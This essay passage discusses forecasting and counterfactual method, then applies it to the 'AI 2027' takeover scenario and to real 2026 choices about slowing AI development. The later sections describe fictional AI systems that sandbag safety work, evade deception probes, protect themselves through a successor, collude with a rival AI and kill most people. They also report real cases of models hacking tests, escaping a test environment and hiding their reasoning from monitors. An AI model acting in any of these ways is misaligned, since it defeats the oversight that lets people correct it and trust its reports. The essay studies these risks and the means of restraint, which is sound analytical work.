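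A historian also has a real past to alter, whereas a forecaster has to write a default path in its place, describing what will happen if nobody takes the step under study. Parts of this path may be fairly secure. *Comparing Political Futures* uses an old distinction between crescive changes, such as demographic cycles, which largely run by themselves, and enacted changes, which depend on what political actors decide. Forecasts of crescive changes are safer. *Exploring Global Futures* similarly recommends building scenarios on a causal analysis of existing structures and processes.

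The enacted parts need more suspicion, especially those everyone agrees on. At its first meeting, the group studying Israel and the Palestinians quickly settled on a two-state solution as the expected future. Its confidence "declined markedly" once members listed the conditions this outcome required and the events that could prevent it. They would probably have missed the problem if they had written only "the peace process continues" and moved on to the alternatives.

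A default path also changes the test of avoidability. The First World War happened, so if nothing in the record changes, the chance of avoiding it is zero, but a future disaster might not happen even on the default path. If its chance on that path is 20%, a useless step will still be followed by no disaster 80% of the time, and P(a) × L(a) will appear to be well above one half. The analyst therefore needs the chance of disaster with and without the step, and can credit the step only with the difference.

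### Departing from the default path

Gordon and Todorova, in *Future studies and counterfactual analysis*, put the counterfactual question in the future tense and treat future decisions as turning points. But some turning points in a scenario are not decisions that anyone could take to avoid the outcome. Stein and colleagues described four routes to a two-state solution. In one, the Labor party returned to power under Ehud Barak and resumed negotiations. This is a small departure because it needs only a different election result, which Israeli voters and politicians could bring about. In another, Iran developed a credible capability in weapons of mass destruction, and Israel gave up policing the Palestinians to concentrate on the new threat. That might have led to a Palestinian state, but Israeli and Palestinian negotiators could not have chosen this route.

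A third route raises the problem of cotenability. An Islamist revolution in a fairly distant country, such as Turkey or Saudi Arabia, might lead Israel to offer the Palestinians a state to strengthen their secular leaders. The route assumes that violence in the occupied territories does not increase much, but Stein and colleagues point out that a revolution nearby could itself increase the violence. An Israeli government would then be unlikely to agree to a Palestinian state. If the revolution came in Jordan, they expected Israel to take direct control of the West Bank instead.

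One scenario can also turn into another. In one scenario, Israel hands over more land without negotiating. If violence rose before the handover, Israel would probably keep the land, and the deadlock would continue. If the Palestinians responded to the handover by declaring independence, the result might be a small state that Israel did not recognise. These links are the forward version of redirecting counterfactuals. An analyst can use them to estimate L(a) by asking which events would lead back to the bad outcome and how often such events occur.

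O(a), the chance that somebody can take the step, is clearly easier to estimate before the outcome is known, because the analyst can ask a minister whether the government would accept a compromise, or a mediator can propose one and see how the government responds. The answers may still mislead, and no archive will open in time to correct them. A government that is willing to compromise has reasons to hide this from its opponent, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Turkey.

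### Indicators instead of archives

An indicator is an event that is more likely on one path than on another. It is useful as evidence only if someone records a date for it and its probability on each path before anyone knows whether it will appear. Stein and colleagues included early indicators in their seven-step method. The first four steps are to identify the driving forces, identify the elements that are already fixed, identify the critical uncertainties, and write the scenarios. The last three are to extract indicators for each scenario, consider the implications, and look for "wild cards" that could change everything. When they published, they had taken only the first four steps, so they had not yet extracted any indicators.

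Their scenarios do suggest some indicators. The table below tests the hypothesis that Israel and the Palestinians would agree on two states by 2002. The probabilities are invented, and each row starts from a 30% belief in the hypothesis.

| Indicator | Chance if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if it appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor wins the next election | 0.80 | 0.45 | 43% | 13% |
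| Israel agrees by the end of 2000 to hand over most of the West Bank | 0.85 | 0.05 | 88% | 6% |
| Violence in the territories rises sharply before 2001 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 11% | 42% |

Barak won the election in May 1999. The Camp David summit failed in July 2000, and the uprising began that September. Someone who had written this table in 1998 would have become somewhat more hopeful in 1999 and much less so by the end of 2000. The scenario itself gives less guidance because its wording shifts from a Labor victory that "will initiate a process leading to a two-state solution" to a Barak government that "could" negotiate one. The failed talks could therefore count for or against the scenario.

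Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, observe that a claim like "if we go down path x, this outcome might happen" is very hard to falsify, because "might" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. They want rival camps to agree, before the evidence arrives, on which results would change their confidence. *Comparing Political Futures* similarly complains that scenario writers often blur the line between predicting events and planning for them. If a writer offers several futures without probabilities, almost no outcome can count against the work.

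Numbers written in advance also determine how far to revise an estimate. Tetlock and colleagues report that forecasters in their research both overreacted and underreacted to news, and that underreacting was the bigger problem. A forecaster who has written "6% if there is no agreement by the end of 2000" will find it harder to lower the estimate from 30% to only 25% if that happens.

Writing down expectations in advance does not stop people from making excuses later. Stein and colleagues published their scenarios early partly so that they could not misremember them. *Forecasting Israeli-Palestinian relations* (2004), apparently part of the same project, tested a computer model built from the reasoning of a group of Middle East scholars. The model generally did better than the comparison forecasts, but when the scholars looked back, they rationalised in the same ways as other experts. According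 to Tetlock and colleagues, two standard excuses are that the predicted event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. Setting a deadline rules out the second excuse, but the first is harder to deal with because it is sometimes true.

### The date by which somebody has to begin

For a future outcome, the most useful date is the one by which action has to begin. Suppose a treaty would take two years to negotiate and would be too late if concluded after 2032. Negotiations would then have to start by 2030, so an indicator that cannot appear before 2031 would not help in deciding whether to start them.

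The estimate of 2032 may be wrong by many years. *Comparing Political Futures* cites the sociologist Randall Collins, who thinks theory can predict large political changes, but only to within decades. If the real closing date is 2029, governments that start in 2030 have lost the option, while those that start several years early have usually lost only some money and goodwill. A forecaster should therefore report a range of closing dates, and governments should usually plan for the early end of it.

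### Imagining that the failure has already happened

People can partly imitate hindsight by supposing that a plan has failed and explaining why. In a 1989 study of this "prospective hindsight", Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave longer explanations of an event when they treated it as certain. Whether they placed the event in the past or the future mattered less. The psychologist Gary Klein later turned the idea into a planning exercise called the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and each member writes down the reasons.

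The exercise is useful for finding possible causes and steps. A group that imagines it is 2035 and a treaty has broken down may think of an unenforceable inspection clause that it would have overlooked if asked only whether the treaty would last. A longer explanation is not necessarily more accurate, though, and nobody can tell in advance which of the imagined causes are real.

The method is a bad way to estimate probabilities. A team that has just written an account of a collapse will probably overestimate the chance of one, because vivid scenarios seem more likely than they are. The team should record its probabilities before the exercise and change them afterwards only for a reason it can state, such as discovering that the inspection clause has no penalty.

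### Unpacking the future

Unpacking carries a similar risk. With past events, it may partly correct hindsight bias, as Tetlock and Lebow hoped, but a forecaster does not know the outcome and so has no hindsight bias to correct. Lebow also describes a deep-rooted tendency to see the future as more contingent than the past. Unpacking could strengthen that tendency until every possible future looks more likely than it is.

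Suppose a forecaster gives a truce a 40% chance of collapsing within the year. Somebody then asks separately for the chance of a collapse caused by a border incident, a coup, an assassination or a dispute over water. The forecaster answers 20%, 15%, 15% and 15%, which add up to 65%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new.

The Israeli-Palestinian group shows that unpacking can still improve a forecast. Its members became less confident in their favoured outcome after examining the steps leading to it. No two-state agreement had been reached by 2002, so their lower confidence was more accurate. A widely expected outcome can distort judgement in much the same way as a known one.

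But the group described four routes to a two-state solution and gave only one short account of continued deadlock. Anyone who judged the outcomes by the number of routes to each would have favoured the two-state solution again. It is safer to describe the default path and its alternatives in equal detail and to make the probabilities add up to 100%.

### Conditional forecasts and the effects of actions

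fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* remarks that every policy proposal is a prediction. It therefore seems natural to ask forecasters how likely a disaster is if governments sign a treaty and how likely it is if they do not, and to treat the difference as the treaty's effect. This can give a completely wrong answer.

Imagine 1,000 possible futures. Governments are cautious in half of them and reckless in the other half. Cautious governments sign the treaty 80% of the time and reckless ones 20% of the time. Disaster follows in 5% of the cautious futures and 35% of the reckless ones, whether or not governments have signed.

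| | Worlds with the treaty | Disasters among them | Worlds without the treaty | Disasters among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious governments | 400 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Reckless governments | 100 | 35 | 400 | 140 |
| All | 500 | 55 (11%) | 500 | 145 (29%) |

An excellent forecaster will say that disaster has an 11% chance if a treaty is signed and a 29% chance if it isn't. Both figures are correct, even though the treaty has no effect. Cautious governments are more likely to sign it, and their caution prevents disasters. If the treaty were imposed on all 1,000 worlds, there would still be 200 disasters.

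To find the effect of the treaty, the analyst has to keep the mix of worlds fixed:

chance of disaster if the treaty is imposed = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 35% = 20%

The same calculation without the treaty also gives 20%. The conditional forecast of 11% uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.5 each. These are the probabilities of each kind of world given that governments have signed.

The error can also make an effective treaty look harmful. Suppose a treaty cuts the risk from 5% to 3% in cautious worlds and from 35% to 25% in reckless ones, but governments sign it mainly out of fear when the danger is high, so 80% of the reckless worlds have the treaty and only 20% of the cautious ones do. The conditional forecasts are then about 21% with the treaty and 11% without it. The treaty appears to nearly double the risk, although having it in every world rather than in none would lower the risk from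 20% to 14%.

Choosing the smallest realistic departure gives some protection. For example, forecasters can ask what happens if ratification was about to fail by one vote and a senator who had missed an earlier vote arrived in time, rather than just what happens "if the treaty passes". A treaty that passes for such a minor reason reveals very little about how cautious governments are. If no such near-accident is available, forecasters can estimate the risk separately for cautious and reckless governments and combine the answers using the original weights. This works only if they have thought of caution as the hidden difference. In a real case there may be several hidden differences, and forecasters can't be sure they have found them all.

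A conditional forecast still works as an indicator. Someone with no influence over the treaty who reads that governments have signed it should lower their risk estimate from 20% to 11%.

### How accurate such forecasts are

The best evidence on accuracy concerns ordinary forecasts of what will happen, not forecasts of what an action would change. Tetlock and colleagues describe a tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2013, with more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and it outperformed the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. Better statistics for combining forecasts contributed more than better recruits, training or teamwork did. The 86.2% figure includes forecasts made shortly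 before a question closed, when the answer was presumably often clear, so it is weak evidence of foresight over several years. In Tetlock's earlier study, 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models.

Conditional forecasts are harder to score. If forecasters estimate the risk both with a treaty and without one, only one of those conditions comes true, so only one estimate can be scored. Even after fifty treaty votes, none of their fifty scores measures the difference in risk between signing and not signing.

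A forecaster can also score better by giving a figure that would mislead a government. In the first treaty example, a forecaster who says 11% for the cases where governments sign has an average Brier score of about 0.098. One who says 20%, the correct risk under an imposed treaty, has a slightly worse score of about 0.106. So a long record of accurate conditional forecasts isn't enough to show that a forecaster understands what actions do.

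Games avoid both difficulties. Lee and colleagues copied a Freeciv game and made one civilisation in the copy a republic. Because they imposed the change themselves, it carried no information about which civilisations tend to become republics. They could also play the game out both with and without the change. When the language models were told of the change, their forecasts improved. This is evidence that the models can judge an action's effect, though only in a world with fixed rules.

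Outside games, the people whose actions are being forecast can read the forecast. *Comparing Political Futures* warns that a prediction may fulfil itself by encouraging policies that bring it about. A warning may also prevent what it predicts. If forecasters announce a 60% chance of war and governments respond by making peace, the forecasters' Brier score is 0.36, worse than if they had said 50%. They can avoid this penalty by making the forecast conditional on the default path, for example by giving a 60% chance of war if neither government changes its policy before June. If either government changes its policy in May, the condition fails and the forecast isn't scored. This is fairer to the forecasters, but it leaves the warnings that governments act on out of the record others use to decide which forecasters to believe.

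## A trial on an AI scenario

Some researchers expect humans to lose control of AI systems within a few years, and others think it will never happen. An analyst can try the same five steps on this outcome by using a published scenario. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how it might happen. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, produced the scenario. It suits the method because it has dates and identified decision-makers, and splits into two endings at a single vote.

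### The story up to the vote

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. A "progress multiplier" of 3 means that the company's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Best system | Multiplier | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | AI starts to speed up OpenBrain's research |
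| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | China steals it the following month |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | The system stops reasoning in text that people can read |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Most of the human researchers can no longer contribute |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Tests suggest that it is working against the company |

OpenBrain trains each system to follow a written set of goals and rules. Getting a system to really adopt such goals is called alignment, and nobody in the story has a reliable way to check for it. In September, researchers notice that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also keep giving warnings about deception and takeover. The researchers write a memo, which somebody leaks to the *New York Times*. In October, the White House sets up an Oversight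 Committee of company leaders and officials.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4, and which side wins depends on the ending.

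In the race ending, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4. Agent-5 gains the government's trust, and in mid-2030 a later system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the company investigates Agent-4, shuts it down and builds a series of safer systems. Humans stay in charge, although only a small committee controls the AI.

### The outcome and the default path

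For this trial, the outcome is that by the end of 2035 AI systems have taken control of a major government or killed most people, against the wishes of those responsible for the systems, and nobody can reverse it. This definition excludes a small group of people using AI to seize power. Some committee members in the slowdown ending fantasise about doing that, so a reader who fears a dictatorship as much as an AI takeover would need a wider definition, and may find that neither ending avoids the wider outcome.

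The race ending can't be the default path, because it already contains the catastrophe. A fairer default is that the leading developers keep competing and governments rely mostly on voluntary commitments. People disagree widely about how dangerous that path is. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from both sides for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning roughly extinction or something equally permanent. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

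The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close, on average, only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. These forecasts were conditional on evidence, so they do not estimate what any policy would achieve.

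The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe and widespread harm in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. This suggests that many sceptics doubt that the harm will come soon more than they doubt that it will come at all. The study predates the faster progress of 2026, and either group might answer differently now.

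Because the catastrophe may never happen, P × L here means the share of the default risk that a step removes for good. If a treaty removed 60% of that risk, a concerned participant's estimate would fall from 20% to 8%, and a sceptic's from 0.12% to about 0.05%. Both could agree that the treaty passes the test of one half, but the sceptic could reasonably refuse to sacrifice much for a reduction of only 0.07 percentage points. The two can therefore discuss whether a step is still open without first agreeing on how likely the catastrophe is.

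### Whether the committee had a real choice

In the race ending, the committee has the authority to stop Agent-4, hears the proposal, and rejects it, but two changed votes would reverse the result. This would be strong evidence in a historical case that the option was open, but it is much weaker here because Kokotajlo and colleagues invented the committee and its votes. The better evidence for a high O is the pressure they describe on the committee, including a public backlash, angry allies and a frightened White House.

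The scenario gives the same facts before both results, so it does not explain why two members would change sides. Better evidence is probably the smallest change that could persuade them. The committee's evidence is weak because the probes often give false alarms. In an invented example, members start out 50% confident that Agent-4 is working against the company, and warnings like these would appear 90% of the time if it is and 60% of the time if it is not. The warnings raise their confidence only to 60%.

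In the slowdown ending, researchers question frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks separately about its earlier research, and the copies contradict one another. If the chance of such contradictions is 80% for a system hiding something and 2% for a harmless one, this evidence raises the probability that Agent-4 is hiding something from 60% to 98%. But the researchers get it only after the committee has voted to slow down.

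At the October meeting, the committee could decide to keep Agent-4 working for two weeks, cut off the memory its copies share, and let outside experts question the frozen copies before a second vote, but neither side proposes this. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain takes much the same measures before it shuts Agent-4 down, and they are enough to expose it. Two weeks of questioning is a smaller departure from the default path than giving up the American lead on circumstantial evidence. Schroeder's test would count it as an option, since the test includes options that people overlooked. But OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week at this point, so even two weeks would leave a dangerous system a lot of time.

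### The altered world

The vote starts a long chain of events in the slowdown ending:

1. The questioning exposes Agent-4.
2. A less capable replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English and cannot hide a plot.
3. Rival American companies cooperate while the president shuts their projects and moves most of their computing power to OpenBrain.
4. China does not go to war or pull far ahead after OpenBrain loses its lead.
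5. By January 2028, new training gives Safer-2 the goals its developers intended.
6. Safer-2 helps to align Safer-3, which designs a trustworthy Safer-4, far more intelligent than any human.
7. Nobody on the committee uses these systems to seize power.

If each step has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole chain has a 21% chance. If each has a 90% chance, the chain has a 48% chance. As with Ferguson's early European Union, these are the probabilities of one route, and other routes may also avoid a takeover.

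Step 3 passes the cotenability test fairly easily. The White House drew up that plan in August, before the endings split, and the plan raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Step 5 is much harder to believe. Agent-4 went wrong because its training rewarded impressive results and could not distinguish honest claims from claims that merely looked honest. OpenBrain solves this problem about three months after the vote. Readable reasoning helps, and AI systems do most of the work. But according to a note in *AI 2027*, the company enlists Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, although it suspects Agent-4 of sabotaging this kind of work.

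Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point. They do not present this ending as a plan, but they think voting to slow down is the better choice.

The altered history also starts returning to its original course. By February 2028 the president has chosen to race China again. In April some of the safety staff beg for more time before the company goes beyond Safer-4, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. DeepCent's misaligned system secretly bargains with Safer-4 for a share of the resources in space. The vote therefore gains about four months and a better training method but does not end the race. L depends on Safer-4 remaining loyal and stronger than its Chinese rival.

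The two endings also cover only half of the possibilities:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Committee keeps using Agent-4 | Race ending | Not described |
| Committee slows down | Not described | Slowdown ending |

Harvey complained of the same gap in arguments about Gore, which usually left out the possibility that Gore won and war still followed. A sceptic would put most of the probability in the top right cell, where the warnings are false alarms or the monitoring works, while a pessimist would put a good deal in the bottom left, where Safer-4 deceives its makers or DeepCent's system takes over first. The value of the vote is the difference in risk between the rows, and two vivid stories make that difference look like 100%.

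### When the alternatives close in the story

The October vote is neither the first nor the last chance to avoid the catastrophe.

| Date in the scenario | Step | Who could take it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Keep AI reasoning in readable text | OpenBrain |
| August 2027 | Respond to China's approaches about arms control | The White House |
| October 2027 | Stop using Agent-4 | The Oversight Committee |
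| November 2027 | Accept China's offer of a pause | The president |
| December 2027 | Switch off Agent-5 | OpenBrain or the government |

The March step may be the easiest, since it requires no agreement with China. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the systems that first automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest English. But OpenBrain would have had to accept slower progress.

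In November China's leader offers large concessions for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate, but the president thinks the United States is winning. *AI 2027* gives December as "probably the last month" in which humans had any plausible chance of control. Even then they could probably switch Agent-5 off, but they do not try because Agent-5 now shapes the evidence the committee sees.

O therefore falls before P does. An analyst who asks whether switching Agent-5 off would have worked will conclude that the outcome was avoidable until December or later, while one who asks whether any official would still have had a reason to switch it off will probably choose November. This differs from July 1914, when leaders ran out of time but could see the war coming.

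### Dates that move

When the scenario came out in April 2025, its makers' forecasts had 2027 as the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Those dates then moved later still. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a revision that put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in 2034. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

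The forecasts then shortened again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The large change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

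Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power 0.8). By that estimate, the real world was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given such a large effect less than a 4% chance by November. Such a large surprise is a reason to doubt the model, and they say they don't yet know what went wrong with it.

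Their methods give a wide range of dates for the automated researcher. The original model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, while extrapolating from staff reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028. A government that needs a year to prepare a rule would miss the first date but could still meet the second. None of these dates is itself a closing date, because people may be able to act after such a system exists or lose the chance before it does.

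### Four real decisions in December 2026

In the ratings that follow, a step is "open" if an identifiable actor could still take it, "narrowing" if it is getting harder to take, "closed" if nobody could realistically take it any more, and "undetermined" if the evidence does not support a choice among these. The ratings concern O, so an open step may still fail.

Each company's leaders decide how much of their research to hand over to AI. Anthropic has defined a threshold for this. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses it when overall progress runs, or seems about to run, at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI helped much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment,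 thinks it already has.

Doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling the staff's speed. If algorithms and computing power normally contribute equally, algorithms have to improve about three times as fast to double the total without extra chips. Researchers also need chips for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress requires nine times the labour. Her range is four to nine times, and she raises her estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

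A company could still restrict its own use of AI researchers, but with each month that passes, doing so would slow it down more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that no bottleneck in sight would stop further acceleration. The main change needed first is for crossing a threshold to trigger limits on internal use, since otherwise the threshold restrains nobody. Even then, a rival that refused similar limits could undo the benefit. The option is narrowing, and if the forecasts are roughly right, it could close at any time from early 2027 to mid-2028.

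METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also gives the doubters some evidence. It agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Automation can therefore advance a long way without a catastrophe, though systems of July 2026 are poor evidence about much more capable ones.

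The leading companies could also slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in an essay on 12 September 2026. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to restrain competition. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

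A coordinated slowdown would count even for Ferguson, who accepts only alternatives that people recorded at the time. The obstacles are legal and practical. According to Stan's (2026) *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, while Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs use both remarks. A waiver or government-led talks would remove much of the legal risk, but the companies would still have to agree on how much to slow down and who would check that they did.

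The suit leaves other routes open. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down alone, and according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. A week later, a Fortune headline reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped from a secure test environment. So a company can pause briefly on its own, but a long pause is harder because its rivals can use the time.

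A joint slowdown is still possible, since the people who would have to agree say they want it and one government could remove the main legal obstacle. But a Chinese developer could undo it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project recommended in July that the United States and China adopt a verified slowdown in which companies would disclose everything except their trained models. If the court allowed the suit to proceed and no waiver followed, a joint slowdown would start to become harder to achieve.

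Outside auditors could have the power to delay a new system, but at present they can only find problems. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a later discrepancy. In its public August report, Anthropic put its acceleration below a factor of two, but it expressed less certainty in the private version, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

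Both reviews appeared about three months after the reports they examined. In the scenario, three months is enough to get from Agent-3 to Agent-5. An auditor who could delay only public releases would also have had no power over Agent-4, because OpenBrain never released it. The company had promised to show models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it took this to mean only deployment outside the company.

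On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. For audits to work as a brake, the standards would have to cover systems used only inside a company and let an auditor hold those systems back. Using audits this way remains possible at least until the standards appear. A company could still make its audit ineffective by withholding evidence the auditor needs.

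Governments could also limit computing power. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but these controls reduce one country's share without setting a limit for everyone. *AI 2027* describes several ways to verify compliance with such a limit, such as inspectors who confirm that chips are switched off, and sealed hardware that reports what each chip is doing. In the story, both countries have worked on the technology, but neither trusts the other enough to use it.

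It is unclear whether a ceiling becomes more or less useful as AI takes over research. If better algorithms currently let the same chips do three times as much each year, algorithms that improve two and a half times as fast would let them do about sixteen times as much, since 3^2.5 is 15.6. But finding better algorithms also requires experiments, which a ceiling would restrict. OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4 speed up its research only fiftyfold because it lacks enough chips for experiments. The rating has to be undetermined until somebody measures which effect is larger.

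| Decision | Who has authority | What could undo it | Sign that it is closing | Rating on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the handover of research to AI | Each developer's leaders | A rival that sets no limit | A company crosses its own threshold and changes nothing | Narrowing |
| Slow down jointly | The leading developers, with American legal permission | A developer outside the agreement | The suit proceeds and no waiver follows | Open |
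| Let auditors delay new systems | The federal government, or developers by contract | Redacted evidence, or internal use outside the audit | The January standards leave out internal use or the power to delay | Open |
| Cap computing power | The American and Chinese governments | Hidden data centres or better algorithms | A developer matches the previous year's best model with a small fraction of the chips | Undetermined |

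### Earlier attempts at restraint

In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A United Nations commission approved the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

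Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that radical proposals can win broad support when a technology seems to threaten human survival, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical. This is a reason for caution about four company heads who agreed to slow down within a day. Their statements are good evidence that the option was open, but weaker evidence that any of the four would accept terms that helped a rival. The order of steps is also a problem again, because a company that stops before the checks are working takes the same risk that each government refused to take in 1946.

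Other attempts at restraint went better. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have delayed or abandoned, including human cloning, some genetic research and many medical trials. For decades, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, although the infection kills about half a million people a year. Grace also argues that countries have little reason to race towards something they expect to kill them. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) adds that historians may underestimate how common restraint is because abandoned technologies are easy to overlook.

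These cases undermine the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. They do not provide a success rate for AI, partly because few of the technologies promised a decisive advantage over a military rival. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons, which some governments did consider militarily useful, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme. For a joint slowdown in AI, L would similarly depend on how soon the other parties could detect cheating.

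### Objections to the trial

Levy advises relying on theory for the period after a branching point, but there is no agreed theory of how AI systems more capable than humans would behave. There is also no record of their past behaviour, whereas a historian of 1914 knows how chancellors and generals acted in other crises. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare forecasting events after October 2027 to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They also think that progress during 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower than they describe.

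Secrecy is another problem, because the important decisions happen inside companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Outsiders therefore have to treat the assessment as testimony, much as historians treat Rusk's letter. They should also avoid counting it several times. Lifland, Cotra and Mowshowitz all became more worried after reading the same report, so their agreement adds little independent evidence about what is happening at Anthropic.

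Historians can also study motives through private papers and recordings. The closest equivalent for an AI system is its written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. *AI 2027* mentions an OpenAI system that cheated on its tests and was easier to catch because it had written "let's hack". This reasoning is becoming a less useful record. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Kennedy also knew that his tapes were running, but he had to do much of his thinking in the meetings to persuade his advisers.

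Lifland and colleagues also advocate an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and their story of a vote to slow down that saves humanity supports that cause. To guard against wishful plotting, they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they invited rivals to write other branches. None of this tests the two missing combinations. In a fairer trial, sceptics would write the version in which the committee keeps Agent-4 and nothing terrible follows, in as much detail as the race ending.

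Because of these objections, the exercise can't give a precise probability that the catastrophe is avoidable. The objections are less serious if the exercise is used only to find the assumptions behind a verdict. Someone who thinks the October vote would have saved humanity has to believe that OpenBrain could fix its training within a few months, and that China would neither attack nor win the race in the meantime. Someone who instead thinks the vote was unnecessary has to explain away the contradictory answers from the frozen copies, or show why a hostile system would have stayed under control.

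Some of the real questions will also soon have public answers. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.12% can both check whether the January standards cover systems that a company never releases.
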